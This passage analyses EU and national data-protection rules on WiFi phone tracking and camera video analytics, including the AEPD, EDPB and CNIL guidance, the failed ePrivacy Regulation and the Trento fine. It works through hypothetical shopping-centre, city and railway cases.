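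Tracking also works better through a hotspot, because a phone usually keeps one address for a network it has joined. When a shopper connects to a shopping centre's free WiFi, the centre can use the login page to ask her, separately from the terms of use, whether it may record her route. If she agrees, the system keeps her phone's positions, and it discards those of people who have not agreed. If she declines, the centre must still let her online, since AEPD does not allow operators to make WiFi access conditional on consent to tracking. The resulting figures cover only people who joined the network and agreed to tracking. This group may include many tourists and teenagers with little mobile data, so the centre cannot assume that other customers move in the same way.

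Employers, schools and public bodies have to be more careful when they rely on consent. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, warns that a clear imbalance of power may prevent people from choosing freely, for example when an employer asks an employee for consent.

Connecting to a network is not in itself consent, and random addresses do not make a connected phone anonymous. The Basque authority addressed the second point in an opinion on a municipal WiFi network, published on Euskadi.eus. According to a report submitted with the request, the recorded identifiers were not personal data because 90% of devices connected with a random address. The authority replied that the address stays the same throughout a connection, so the operator can link everything the device does during that time. It added that places and times may be enough to identify someone, alone or together with other data.

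### What an opt-out list can do

Many operators have offered an opt-out instead, so people must act to avoid tracking rather than to allow it. The EDPS expected most people to accept the default because they lack the time or interest to change it. The Article 29 Working Party objected to the number of opt-out lists people would have to join. A commuter who passes the sensors of a railway station, two shopping centres and a city council would have to find and register with four operators. The Working Party called this an unacceptable burden and wanted a technical standard that would let phones signal their owners' objections automatically. The EDPS suggested a single opt-out for all operators, similar to the registers for people who do not want sales calls.

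Operators could hardly argue that an opt-out was technically possible but an opt-in was not. The EDPS noted that an operator that checks each phone's address against a list of people who have refused could just as well check it against a list of people who have agreed. The two methods differ only in how the operator treats phones that are not on the list.

Both kinds of list work poorly now that phone makers have phones change their addresses to protect privacy. AEPD acknowledges this problem for opt-outs but still requires operators to offer an opt-out if they rely on legitimate interests or a public task. An automatic signal from the phone would avoid the problem because it would not depend on a fixed address.

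### The special rule that failed

On 10 January 2017, the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. Article 8(2) of the proposal prohibited collecting the signals that a device emits to connect to other equipment, with two exceptions. Operators could collect the signals to make the connection itself. They could also collect them if they took suitable security measures and displayed a clear notice of how and why they did so, who was responsible, and how people could stop or reduce the collection.

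The Working Party listed this second exception among its four points of "grave concern". An operator could apparently comply by telling people to switch off their devices. The proposal also set no clear limit on what data operators could collect or how they could use it, although MAC addresses remain personal data even after hashing. The new law would therefore have protected people less than the GDPR, which requires more than informing them. The EDPS called the exception a nearly blanket permission for any purpose. It saw no reason why the proposal should require telecom companies to get consent to process a customer's location but exempt sensor operators. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued in *Proposal for a Regulation on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2017) that consent should be the general rule for this tracking too.

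Neither authority wanted to ban counting. In the Working Party's view, an operator that followed people over time, for instance across several shops, would probably need their consent. Without consent, it had to anonymise the data, preferably at once. If the purpose made that impossible, the operator could keep identifiable data for a while under four conditions:

- it used the data only for statistical counting;
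- it limited the tracking in time and space to what the count strictly required;
- it deleted or anonymised the data immediately afterwards;
- people had an effective way to opt out.

The Working Party gave the queue at a security checkpoint as an example. A sensor before the checkpoint records a phone's address at 10:02, and a sensor behind it records the same address at 10:19. The operator can display a waiting time of 17 minutes and must then delete the address, which is no longer needed for the calculation. The operator also has no reason to keep the address if the traveller leaves the queue. An operator counting the customers inside a shop does not need a second signal, so the Working Party expected it to anonymise the addresses immediately and store none permanently.

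The European Parliament (2017) adopted these conditions almost word for word. In October that year, its civil liberties committee deleted the Commission's notice exception and required either consent or the four controls. It also specified that an objection must not affect how the device works, which ruled out telling people to turn off WiFi as a way to object. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, did not agree on its own text until February 2021. That text also dropped the idea that a notice was enough, but it did not require an opt-out.

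| | What operators could do without consent | When they had to delete or anonymise the data | How people could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2017 | Collect signals for any purpose after displaying a notice | No specific rule | Any measures described in the notice |
| Parliament's committee, 2017 | Count people | Immediately after the count | An effective objection that leaves the phone working |
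| Council, 2021 | Collect signals for statistics, with a notice | As soon as the statistics no longer require them | Any measures described in the notice |

The Council's explanatory text also described counting the people in a queue or an area as statistical, but it excluded following individuals over time, "including repeated visits to specified locations". A shop would therefore have needed consent to find out how many customers came back. By 2021, the two institutions held similar positions on phone sensors, and both were closer to the privacy authorities' position than to the Commission's proposal.

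The regulation failed over other matters. Foo (2025) reports in *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* that member states disagreed about cookies and about detecting and deleting child sexual abuse material. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated given newer legislation. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The 2002 directive therefore stayed in force, as heise online explained in *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*.

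### Does a listening sensor gain access to a phone?

That directive has no separate rule on emitted signals, so it covers passive sensors only if they fall under the general device rule in Article 5(3). This rule requires consent for "the gaining of access to information already stored" on a device, as quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent*. In the Västerås case, the Swedish telecoms regulator thought that routers that only receive signals do not gain such access.

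The EDPB published Guidelines 2/2023 on the scope of Article 5(3) in November 2023 and a slightly revised version in October 2024. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the EDPB's reading of "storage", "information" and "access" as very wide. The guidelines can support either answer on whether Article 5(3) covers passive sensors. The EDPB describes gaining access as an active step by an organisation, usually instructing the device to send information back, and a sensor that only receives sends no instruction. But the EDPB also considers that one organisation may cause the device to send the information while another receives it, for example through a protocol that both use. A strict authority could apply this to WiFi, because the phone's software sends out a stored address under a common standard and the sensor operator uses that address.

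The Swedish regulator's reading fits the wording of Article 5(3) better, since "gaining access" suggests more than picking up what a phone broadcasts to everyone nearby. The Commission also thought it necessary in 2017 to propose a separate paragraph for emitted signals, and AEPD discusses legitimate interests as a possible basis for WiFi tracking, a discussion that would be pointless if Article 5(3) always required consent. The argument is weaker for sensors that also transmit, because a sensor that sends messages designed to make phones reveal more about themselves resembles a website that instructs a browser to return a cookie.

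When the Commission gave up the ePrivacy Regulation, it planned a package of changes to EU digital law for the end of 2025, according to BfDI, Germany's federal data-protection authority. The resulting Digital Omnibus proposal would move the device rule into the GDPR where the information is personal data. Consent would remain the main requirement. The proposal keeps the wording about access to data already stored, so it would not settle whether the rule covers passive sensors. A new exception would let an online service provider measure its own audience in aggregate without consent. A news website could use it to count readers, but a shopping centre could not use it to count phones in its corridors, because that does not measure the use of an online service. The changes needed approval from Parliament and the Council, which had failed to agree on the ePrivacy Regulation.

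### What the Spanish authorities demand

In their guide, Spain's AEPD and its three regional counterparts start from the operator's purpose. They point out that WiFi tracking is only a means to a purpose, such as preventing overcrowding in a hall. The operator therefore has to compare sensors with other means before installing them.

The operator normally has to do so in a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR itself requires one for large-scale monitoring of public places. An operator must also carry one out if its plan meets two or more criteria on AEPD's published list, which include monitoring people's location, processing data on a large scale, combining databases and using new technology. Most sensor networks in a shopping centre would meet at least two. The authorities conclude that WiFi tracking will generally require an assessment, and recommend one even if the operator is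 unsure, a point that the Catalan authority, APDCAT, repeated when it announced the guide. If the operator is a public body, AEPD suggests that it may be appropriate to let the affected citizens give their opinion.

The assessment has to show that the system is suitable, necessary and proportionate. A system may be unsuitable because its counts are inaccurate. If the law allows no more than 30 people in a room, for example, a sensor might report 28 when 33 are present, because some visitors have no phone or an empty battery, while others carry two. AEPD considers WiFi tracking unsuitable for checking such limits. A rougher estimate may be enough for staffing decisions, but the operator should decide in advance how accurate it has to be.

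All six legal bases appear in the guide, though AEPD considers most of them rarely usable:

- Consent can work after someone has joined the network.
- A contract can justify tracking if a customer has asked for a location service that requires it.
- A legal obligation must come from EU law or a rule with the force of law, and must make the tracking necessary.
- Vital interests might justify a search for a missing person.
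- A public task requires a law that gives the public body a specific power.
- Legitimate interests are available to private operators that pass the balancing test.

Among private operators, a shop has the strongest case if it anonymises the data promptly, produces only visitor totals and maps of busy areas, and collects nothing outside its own premises. A larger area, a longer period or figures on repeat visits make it harder to pass the test, partly because people have no practical way to object.

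Many of the required safeguards come from a 2019 AEPD legal report. Operators should anonymise the data as early as possible, preferably on the sensor. They must limit the area, record positions only in zones of interest, and avoid a continuous record of someone's movements. AEPD also recommends that they run the sensors only when necessary, exclude devices such as medical implants, and not capture the names of networks a phone is looking for. They should set retention periods even for anonymised data, because some risk of identification remains. They should also test whether anybody can identify people from the results, and AEPD advises having an outside party repeat these tests regularly.

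One of the technical suggestions is to keep only part of each address. With 14 bits, there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible codes. If 1,000 phones are in a room, the chance that a particular phone shares its code with another is about

999 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 6%,

which is accurate enough for many counts. In a city with a million phones, about 61 would share each code, so the code alone would say little about whose phone it was. But a phone with a fixed address would still have the same code the next day. AEPD therefore also suggests salted hashes with a different salt for each location, replaced every 12 or 24 hours. Cutting the address does not help if the system recognises phones by their technical fingerprints. In that case, the operator has to remove some of those details when it captures them.

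AEPD rules out several uses:

- Private operators may not track people on public roads.
- Nobody may track people in places such as toilets, where it would intrude too far on their privacy.
- Areas that may reveal sensitive information, such as shelves of health products, require consent.
- Operators may not combine the location data with card payments, surveillance images or other sources that could identify the person.
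- They may not combine data about the same person from different operators' premises, and an operator with several premises must use different identifiers in each.
- They may not give a phone the same identifier on different visits to the same place.

The bans on combining data are aimed partly at suppliers that serve many shops, and AEPD wants contracts to prohibit these suppliers from using the data for their own purposes. In one of its examples, a security company's system covers 30% of a city's commercial premises. A breach exposes five years of records that the company has not yet anonymised, causing more harm than a breach of any single shop's data could.

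The AEPD mentions ways to inform people, such as signs throughout the covered area, icons, public campaigns and voice alerts. It recommends that public bodies publish a register of their street sensors, the purpose with start and end dates, an extract from the impact assessment and information about how they anonymise the data.

### A shopping centre that wants repeat-visit figures

An invented case illustrates the three steps of the legitimate-interests test. The owner of a shopping centre wants to know what share of visitors return within 30 days, to judge whether its events bring people back. It plans to store a hashed code for each phone for a month and count the codes that reappear. It will put up signs and publish only percentages.

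The owner has to show a lawful and specific interest. Measuring the effect of events qualifies, and in the Bluetrace case the Dutch authority accepted visitor statistics as a legitimate interest. Collecting the data in case they prove useful later would not be enough.

It then has to show that it needs the codes. The obvious alternative is to ask people. If staff interview 1,000 randomly chosen visitors and 40% have been there in the past month, the usual margin of error is

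1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.03,

or three percentage points either way. People may misremember, and interviews cost money every time, but a few surveys a year could show whether the share has risen from 30 to 40%. The centre could also measure return visits among customers who agree to it in a loyalty app.

The sensors may even give a worse answer. Suppose that the true share of returning visitors is 40% and that the system recognises only phones with fixed addresses, at most 10% by AEPD's estimate. It will then find a return rate of at most

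0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

The owner could base its percentage only on phones with fixed addresses, but those phones tend to be older and the people carrying them may shop differently. Or it could add fingerprinting, but that would intrude further on privacy and still sometimes confuse phones of the same model. Either way, the owner would find it hard to argue that surveys are too inaccurate and the sensors are not.

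Even if the owner convinces the authority that the tracking is necessary, it must still weigh its interest against the effects on visitors, including what they can reasonably expect. Shoppers may expect the centre to count them at the door, but probably not to recognise their phones three weeks later. For people who come often, such as staff and neighbours, a month of codes shows their routine. They have no reliable way to opt out, and the owner gains a somewhat better idea of which events to repeat.

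The strongest precedent in the owner's favour is the Täby decision of 2012, in which the Swedish authority allowed a company to store hashed number plates and report how often drivers from an area returned. Later decisions and guidance are stricter. The Dutch authority allowed Bluetrace to keep data for only 24 hours, even for customers inside shops, and AEPD's guide prohibits reusing an identifier for the same phone on different visits. The centre would therefore probably fail the balancing test, and in Spain its plan would conflict with the guide. It could still use a new salt each day to measure how long people stay and which entrances they use, as long as it deletes the codes once it has the totals. To measure return visits, it would have to survey its customers or ask for their consent in an app.

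### Why a city needs a law

A city that wants the same figures cannot rely on legitimate interests when it performs its official tasks. Consent is no easier to obtain in a city square than in a shopping centre, and its validity is more doubtful because of the imbalance of power between citizen and authority. The remaining legal basis is normally a public task laid down in law.

Both the Dutch authority, in the Enschede case, and AEPD consider a general duty to run the city well insufficient to justify WiFi tracking. AEPD expects the city to name a rule with the force of law that gives it a specific power, and to show that WiFi tracking is necessary and proportionate for using that power. The rule must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how the city will apply it, and must include measures that ensure lawful and fair processing. Spain had no express legislation on WiFi tracking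 when the guide appeared, and AEPD recommended that lawmakers pass some.

A private company can count pedestrians without any special law, but there are reasons to require one for a city. People can avoid a shop more easily than the streets between their home and their work, and AEPD stresses that they expect to move freely in public spaces without being monitored. A law also lets elected representatives decide in advance whether a city may track phones at all. Without one, the officials who order the sensors make that decision, and AEPD warns that many operators rely on purely commercial information instead of independent advice.

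Even a precise law would not justify every sensor, because the city would still have to show that it needs phone data for the task. That depends on what other ways of counting are available.

### Counters that need no phones

To limit the number of people in a building, an operator can use staff at the door, light barriers, pressure mats, or sensors that measure volume or carbon dioxide. If a light barrier has registered 1,200 people coming in and 450 going out, the operator knows that 750 are inside without receiving anything from their phones. AEPD also lists video surveillance with some analysis as an alternative, but this may involve personal data too, so it is not necessarily less intrusive than phone tracking.

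Phone tracking is not necessary if such a counter serves the purpose reasonably well, or if the operator already has a working system. AEPD gives the example of the entrances to a mass event, where organisers want to know whether an access road is becoming congested. If existing cameras or people counters show this, WiFi sensors add an unnecessary risk. The organisers must also be able to act on the result, for example by redirecting the crowd, because measuring congestion does not protect anyone by itself.

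The strength of the case for phone tracking depends on what the operator wants to know. A shop that wants to keep each room below its occupancy limit would need only the number of devices present, and perhaps only the number of probe requests, without any identifiers. A museum that wants to know the order in which visitors see its rooms has to recognise each phone from one room to the next, at least until the visit ends. A light barrier cannot do this, so the museum has a better argument for phone tracking than a city that only wants to know how busy a street is.

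The GDPR's test is whether another method could reasonably achieve the purpose. An operator need not post staff at every corner around the clock, but a sensor does not become necessary just because it is cheaper than a light barrier. The comparison can change as simpler counters improve, and AEPD expects operators to keep checking whether they still need the tracking and to set a date on which it ends.

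## The first rules for cameras that analyse people, 2019 to 2024

An operator that stops using phone sensors may already have cameras, which software can turn into people counters. The EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* on 29 January 2020, after consulting the public on a draft from July 2019. These GDPR guidelines mostly concern ordinary surveillance, but they also cover software that counts, classifies or recognises people. CNIL published a more detailed position on such software in July 2022, concluding that most uses in French public spaces needed a legal text to authorise them.

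### When an image becomes biometric data

The EDPB considered simple counting less intrusive than biometric recognition. Some cameras fall outside the GDPR, such as a parking camera that records neither number plates nor anything else that could identify passers-by. A people counter could also fall outside it if its images were too coarse to recognise anyone.

Article 9's ban on biometric identification applies only if the software measures bodily or behavioural features to uniquely identify someone. The EDPB gave the example of advertising screens in a shop. Article 9 does not apply if the software estimates a customer's age and sex, chooses an advertisement and creates no template for recognising her. It applies from the start if the shop stores a template of her face so that other screens can keep showing her tailored advertisements, even if the shop never learns her name.

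The EDPB therefore treated recognising a returning visitor as identifying that person. AP made a similar argument about phones in the Enschede case, but too late for the court to consider it. But the EDPB was interpreting the rule on biometric data, and did not say whether recognising a phone also identifies its owner.

A private company that uses face recognition will usually need explicit consent from everyone whose face the camera measures. If a hotel wants an alert when a VIP arrives, it needs consent from all the other guests too, because the software has to measure their faces to tell that they are not the VIP. Deleting their templates as quickly as possible does not remove the need for consent. IMY had been more lenient about phone addresses in Västerås, where it accepted storage for a few seconds without consent, but Article 9 does not cover phone addresses.

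The guidelines leave some doubt about whether Article 9 applies to software that follows people from camera to camera by their clothes and build. An operator has a fair argument that it does not apply if the software uses only clothing, which is not a bodily feature. The argument is weaker if the software also measures gait, which, like height, is a bodily feature.

Even if Article 9 does not apply, the operator needs a legal basis under Article 6. In its 2022 draft, CNIL rejected legitimate interests as a basis for cameras that choose advertisements by people's age, gender or apparent emotions, and found no other suitable basis, according to IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*. The shop's first advertising screen could satisfy the EDPB on biometric data and still be unlawful in France.

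### A marked entrance is not consent

The EDPB accepted consent to systematic video monitoring only in exceptional cases. The controller would have to prove that each person agreed before being filmed, and that it stopped using the data of anyone who withdrew consent. Walking through a marked gate or corridor into a filmed area does not count as consent.

Signs do not help the controller in the balancing test for legitimate interests either. The test considers what people can reasonably expect, which the EDPB judged by what an objective third party would expect in the situation, and a shop owner cannot change customers' expectations by putting a notice on the door. Bank customers may expect a camera at a cash machine, but people in a park, restaurant or gym can expect not to be monitored.

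The interest must be real and current. A shop that fears vandalism can point to damage at neighbouring shops, but national crime figures are not enough. The controller also has to document the purpose of every camera, and "for your safety" is too vague. Defining the purpose properly matters for video analytics because otherwise nobody can judge whether a new use is compatible with the original one.

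### Why CNIL saw a new kind of surveillance

CNIL published its draft position on 14 January 2022, accepted comments until 11 March, and adopted the final version after considering them. The position covered augmented cameras in public spaces, whether they detect objects, follow movements or sort people by age group. According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, it excluded face recognition and other biometric systems, delayed analysis of recordings, sound detection and scientific research.

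French law on public security cameras did not mention video analytics software. CNIL rejected one possible reading of the law, that cities could add the software to cameras they already operated lawfully if they followed the general data protection rules. It told members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that the software brought "a change of scale and nature" in the surveillance of the population.

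With ordinary cameras, a few operators look at some of the images. Suppose that a city has 50 cameras running day and night. In 30 days, they produce

50 × 24 × 30 = 36,000 hours of video.

One person watching a single screen for eight hours a day would need 4,500 working days to see it all. In practice nobody watches all of it, and operators soon lose concentration. French interior ministry officials cited research in which operators missed up to 45% of the activity on screen after 12 minutes and up to 95% after 22 minutes. The officials gave this as a reason to use software, which examines every person in every frame, but it also shows how much of what ordinary cameras film goes unnoticed.

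CNIL was also concerned that one system could serve an almost unlimited number of uses. In a trial in Reims in 2020 and 2021, for example, the defence and technology company Thales tested a program for detecting fare evasion and antisocial behaviour on public transport, vandalism of cameras, and gatherings during the Covid pandemic, and for analysing traffic accidents. Thales reported that the program made the analysis of footage 30 times faster. The members of parliament who heard its evidence regretted that the city had apparently not told its residents or its council about the trial.

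The people being filmed cannot see what the software does or what decisions follow. Near a hospital or a place of worship, the software may also process sensitive data on a large scale. CNIL considered that these risks remained even if the system deleted or anonymised the images immediately.

Jean-Michel Mis, a former member of parliament, had taken a milder view in a 2021 report to the prime minister. He acknowledged the risks to freedom of expression and movement, but argued that the software need not intrude on private life, because its aim was to detect danger in a particular place, not to learn about individuals. This argument is persuasive for a program that measures how full a square is, but less so for one that flags a man for loitering, since the guard who receives the alert will go and speak to him.

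CNIL similarly rated systems that lead to decisions about individuals as generally more intrusive than those that produce totals or lead to decisions about a whole group. The risk also depends on the place and the people there. For instance, targeted advertising near a school would worry CNIL more than the same advertising in an office district.

### Which uses need a law

CNIL did not consider augmented cameras unlawful in themselves, but it found no legislation that expressly allowed public authorities to use them to prevent or punish offences. Under Article 34 of the French Constitution, only parliament may set the rules on the fundamental guarantees for civil liberties. CNIL concluded that this covered police use of the cameras, even if limited in time and area.

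Many less intrusive uses also need a legal text, because people cannot exercise their right to object. Article 23 of the GDPR allows a country to restrict this right by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. In a legal summary from November 2024, CNIL accepted that a government regulation could be enough. By then it also accepted that a public body could adopt the text itself within its own area of responsibility, though not for policing.

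| Use of the software | What CNIL requires |
|---|---|
| A city detects illegal rubbish dumping in order to intervene or start proceedings | A specific act of parliament |
| An operator uses cameras for another purpose, and people cannot object effectively | At least a regulation that meets the conditions of Article 23 |
| A metro operator displays which carriages are least crowded | No special authorisation if the results are anonymous and the conditions for statistics apply |

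CNIL requires an act of parliament before a city may use software to detect even a minor offence such as dumping a mattress, including where the city already has a lawful camera on the corner. An officer who happens to see the mattress on screen can act on it. Software needs separate authorisation because it would have to monitor everyone who passes in order to catch the few who dump something. Parliament first authorised augmented cameras in 2023, for a temporary trial at large events.

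### An objection that a camera cannot obey

According to the EDPB, people may exercise their right to object when they enter a filmed area, while they are there or after they leave. Unless the controller has compelling grounds to continue, it must either be able to immediately stop the camera from processing their data or obtain everyone's approval before they enter. The second option is available only in areas that citizens have no right to enter, so it cannot be used in a street.

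CNIL reasoned that the right to object must be effective at all times, which is impossible if a camera cannot avoid analysing people who have objected. Exemptions would also defeat the purpose of some systems, such as those for detecting thieves, because thieves could opt out.

Several organisations had suggested ways to object on the spot, such as making a particular gesture or wearing a sign or special clothing. CNIL rejected these in its draft as too great a burden on people. They would also have protected people only in part, since the software has to analyse someone's image to detect the gesture, sign or clothing. A list of objectors would be worse, because the operator would have to store templates of their faces and compare every passer-by with those templates to recognise them.

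Objecting after being filmed works if the recording is still stored. In another of the EDPB's examples, a convenience store films the area outside its entrance to deter vandalism, and a passer-by asks it to erase her images. If nothing happened while she was there, the store has no reason to keep them and must comply. But if a counting program has already deleted the images, there is nothing left to erase. Fast deletion is otherwise good for privacy, but it makes later objections less effective.

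CNIL's argument is strong when someone has good grounds to object. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could have such grounds, but a transport company could exclude her from the analysis only by switching off the camera. Operators could reply that CNIL demands too much, since the right to object is not absolute. A company might also argue that it can answer each objection individually without a regulation, but it is not really weighing objections if it can never grant one.

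The rules are even stricter for advertisers, since people can object to direct marketing without giving a reason. In July 2025, CNIL also opposed cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops, partly because customers could not exercise their right to object, according to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025).

### The exception for statistics

CNIL's main exception to the need for a legal text is for statistics. ActuIA reported that CNIL's final position, adopted in July 2022, considered that operators could already use cameras for anonymous statistics without a special legal framework.

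The system may produce only anonymous totals and may not keep the images. Any later decision must rest on those totals, not on data about the people filmed. The purpose must also not be "directly operational", which means the system may calculate, display or publish figures but may not be used to trigger an immediate decision.

In these circumstances, French law allows the operator to exclude the right to object. The GDPR provides for this if the statistics are necessary for a task in the public interest. Other operators can use a French decree of 2019 if objections would make the results unreliable, if no workable way to object exists, or if every way to object would intrude on people more than the counting does.

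CNIL's example is a metro operator whose cameras measure how full each carriage is. A screen on the platform shows waiting passengers where there is room. CNIL regards this as information rather than an operational decision, since passengers choose where to board. The example also meets a condition in the 2022 draft, which required any measure to affect people other than those filmed.

If the cameras instead face the platform, and staff close the entrance when the software counts more than 400 people, the exception does not apply, because the system now serves an immediate decision that affects the crowd it has filmed. The operator would need a legal text for this use, even though the count is just as anonymous as the one on the screen. This use also has the greater safety benefit, since closing the entrance may prevent a crush. CNIL's distinction is clear enough to apply, but it does not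 always match the risk to privacy.

### What industry, cities and critics replied

Businesses mainly wanted to know what they were allowed to do. In its *Réponse à consultation* (2022), the retail federation PERIFEM supported CNIL's initiative as a first step towards greater legal certainty. The video-security association AN2V used its *Projet de position CNIL* (2022) to comment on the right to object, proportionality, statistics and the software's versatility.

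ACN (2022), which represents digital security companies, proposed grouping uses into well-defined families. Alerts would help a human operator decide but would not automatically trigger a particular decision. CNIL also distinguished between uses, but it demanded a law even when a person reviewed the alerts. The software has already analysed everyone in the picture by the time a person reviews an alert.

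Cities had to consider that several departments might use the same images. The data protection office of Ville et Eurométropole de Strasbourg (2023), which administers Strasbourg and its surrounding municipalities, consulted the staff who run the security cameras, the traffic service and the archives before it replied. It also planned to share its work with elected representatives and the local ethics committee on video surveillance.

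The think tank Renaissance Numérique used the subtitle of its reply, *Caméras intelligentes* (2022), to urge against opening a new breach in the rule of law. The French digital-ethics committee, CNPEN (2022), objected to the words "intelligent" and "augmented" because it thought they attributed human qualities to technical devices. CNIL kept "augmented", in quotation marks.

In its final position, CNIL still said that most uses required a legal text and recommended using the cameras as little as possible. Companies continued to complain about the delay. Xavier Fischer, president of the start-up Datakalab, told members of parliament in October 2022 that the authorities' indecision had weakened many small firms that had invested in the technology. The members agreed that uncertainty had slowed or ended some trials, but they accepted CNIL's view that parliament had to set the rules.

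### Security footage as visitor statistics

An operator can use a camera for a new purpose without altering it. The EDPB warned that people who accept a camera for security may not expect the operator to use it for marketing or to check on employees. It gave the example of a car park that films its barrier to settle claims for damage. The car park may send the recording of an accident to its lawyer, because that is the original purpose, but it may not publish the recording online for amusement. Reuse for visitor statistics or software training is harder to judge.

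A hypothetical town has 12 security cameras on its market square and deletes the recordings after 30 days. The council is considering longer market hours and wants to know how many people are on the square each hour. It proposes running counting software on the existing cameras.

The GDPR's rule on statistics helps the council argue that the new use is compatible with the original purpose, as long as it adds suitable safeguards. The software could count people in low-resolution live images, save no pictures and give the council only hourly totals. Nobody would learn anything about a particular visitor, and the decision on market hours would affect everyone equally.

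That does not yet make the plan lawful. In an unpublished opinion of October 2021, described in the Assemblée nationale's report, the French Conseil d'Etat considered analysing security footage with artificial intelligence to be a separate processing operation from the video surveillance itself. On this view, the council has to justify the counting in its own right. It might still try to rely on the rules under which it installed the cameras, because a recital in the GDPR suggests that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. CNIL also expects the council to name its actual goal, such as managing public space, because "analysing images" describes only a method.

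The council then has to show that it needs the software. A light barrier can count people at a door but not on an open square with many ways in. But an employee could count visitors by hand on a few market days. If that is accurate enough for one decision about opening hours, the council does not need permanent counting.

The council's case becomes weaker if it also asks for last month's figures, because the software would have to analyse stored recordings, and CNIL's exception is for statistics produced without keeping images. The council could not keep recordings beyond the 30 days to build a longer series. Its case would also be weaker if it wanted to know which shops people visit after the market, because the software would have to follow individuals across the square before producing a total.

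There is also a risk that the council will keep the cameras for the new purpose after it no longer needs them for security. The EDPB recommends that controllers regularly reassess whether they still need video surveillance, for example once a year. If crime on the square falls and the security need ends, the council cannot keep 12 detailed security cameras just because the market office relies on the counts. It would have to justify cameras for counting alone, which would probably require fewer cameras and much coarser images.

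### Security footage as training material

Training software is harder to justify, although developers sometimes need the footage. In October 2022, the French railway company SNCF and the interior ministry tested several programs at the Gare du Nord in Paris, at night and with volunteers. Of the three programs for detecting people on the ground, two missed almost every case and the third raised dozens of false alarms. The programs for detecting weapons also performed poorly. Ministry officials thought the developers had used training images too different from those at the station, and that training the programs on images from the Gare du Nord would solve the problem.

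Suppose that a railway operator wants to give a supplier its security footage to improve the detection of falls. Assume that the supplier needs 500 falls and that a camera records one every 100 hours. That requires

500 × 100 = 50,000 hours of video.

Twenty cameras produce 480 hours of footage a day, so collecting 50,000 hours would take about 104 days. If each fall takes 20 seconds, the falls last less than three hours in total. Nearly all the footage would show people waiting for a train. The supplier needs some of this footage to train the program not to raise an alarm when someone sits down, but it does not need 50,000 hours of it.

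The link between security and training is fairly close if the finished program will protect passengers at the same station, but much weaker if the supplier will sell it to shopping centres. Doing so would also make the supplier a controller.

The consequences for passengers are also more serious than those of counting. Someone has to find and label the clips, so strangers would watch people fall, some of whom may be ill or drunk. The clips would leave the station, and the supplier might keep them for years.

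The exception for statistics offers the supplier little help because, although training extracts general patterns from many images, its purpose is to produce a program that raises alerts about individual people. The supplier could argue that it is doing scientific research, which the GDPR also treats as a compatible purpose under suitable safeguards. A recital in the GDPR interprets research broadly, to include technological development. But the supplier would still need a legal basis and have to limit the data as far as possible.

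The operator therefore has the strongest case if it starts by recording volunteers falling in the station, as the Gare du Nord test suggests it could. If the program still fails in a crowd, the operator could add a small number of real clips, blurred where possible. It should keep control of those clips, forbid the supplier to reuse them elsewhere, and delete them when training ends. Handing over the whole archive would be hard to defend as either necessary or compatible with the purpose for which the footage was recorded.

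For the trial at large events, the French legislature expressly allowed the state to keep selected footage for up to a year to train the software, as CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for* explains. Ordinary security recordings could be kept for no more than 30 days, so without this rule most of the footage would have been deleted before developers could use it.

### Street video and sound in Trento

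The northern Italian city of Trento relied on research to justify a new use of its security cameras. It took part in two EU-funded projects, MARVEL and PROTECTOR, connected with its "smart city" plans. On 11 January 2024, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, declared the city's processing of personal data in both projects unlawful and fined it 50,000 euros. The Garante announced the decision on 25 January. Caso (2024) describes the forty-page decision in *Verso una città smart e dispotica*.

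For MARVEL, the city used video from cameras it had installed for urban security and sound from microphones placed for the project, according to ANCE's *Garante; NO all’intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024). PROTECTOR concerned the safety of places of worship. The projects also used content from social networks. Statewatch's *Italy* describes their general aim as developing technology to detect crime in urban areas.

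The developers had trained the software on public datasets, according to CISO2CISO. It detected objects and movements and looked for unusual patterns in how people moved. The case was therefore about recording and analysing life in Trento's streets as well as training software.

Digital Watch's *Italian municipality fined €50,000 for data privacy breach in AI use* reports that the Garante found the city's anonymisation insufficient. Street recordings are difficult to anonymise without losing what makes them useful. If an operator blurs a face, the picture still shows the person's clothes, build and companions, and the time and place. Distorting a voice leaves the words intact, and speakers may mention a name, an illness or an address.

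Because the data were still personal, Trento needed a legal basis for the projects, and the Garante found that it had not shown one. The Garante also objected to the city sharing the data with third parties. EU funding for the research did not authorise the city to record people. Trento had much the same problem as Enschede, where the AP found no law specific enough to let the city track phones for visitor counts. Trento's data were more revealing, because a microphone can pick up a private conversation.

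The GDPR's favourable rule on research could at most have helped with the existing video. The city had collected that video for security and could argue that research was a compatible new purpose. It had installed the microphones for MARVEL, so it had no earlier lawful collection of sound to reuse. Places of worship also required particular care, because Article 9 applies if someone analyses the footage to find out people's religion, although the EDPB does not regard every image of a church as sensitive data.

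The Garante considered the surveillance massive and invasive, and warned that it could change how people behave in public and even how they exercise their democratic freedoms. Someone who knows that a lamp post may hold a microphone might avoid talking about politics near it, even if the software only looks for signs of crime. A third Trento project received no penalty because it had not yet processed any data.

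In 2025, opponents on the city council were still asking in a written question whether the administration had deleted the video and sound recordings and the material from Twitter and YouTube (Comune di Trento, 2025). The city had shared data with third parties, so deleting its own copies would not necessarily remove every copy.

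## France tests and limits algorithmic video surveillance, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the French Parliament allowed police forces and transport operators to test software that analyses live camera images at large events. The trial ended on 31 March 2025. Its official evaluation found that the software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well but was unreliable for abandoned bags and very poor at detecting fires and falls. CNIL ordered several municipalities to stop using similar software unlawfully outside the trial. In January 2026, the Conseil d'Etat ruled that existing law did not let Nice use live analysis even to detect cars parked illegally outside schools.

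### The Olympic law

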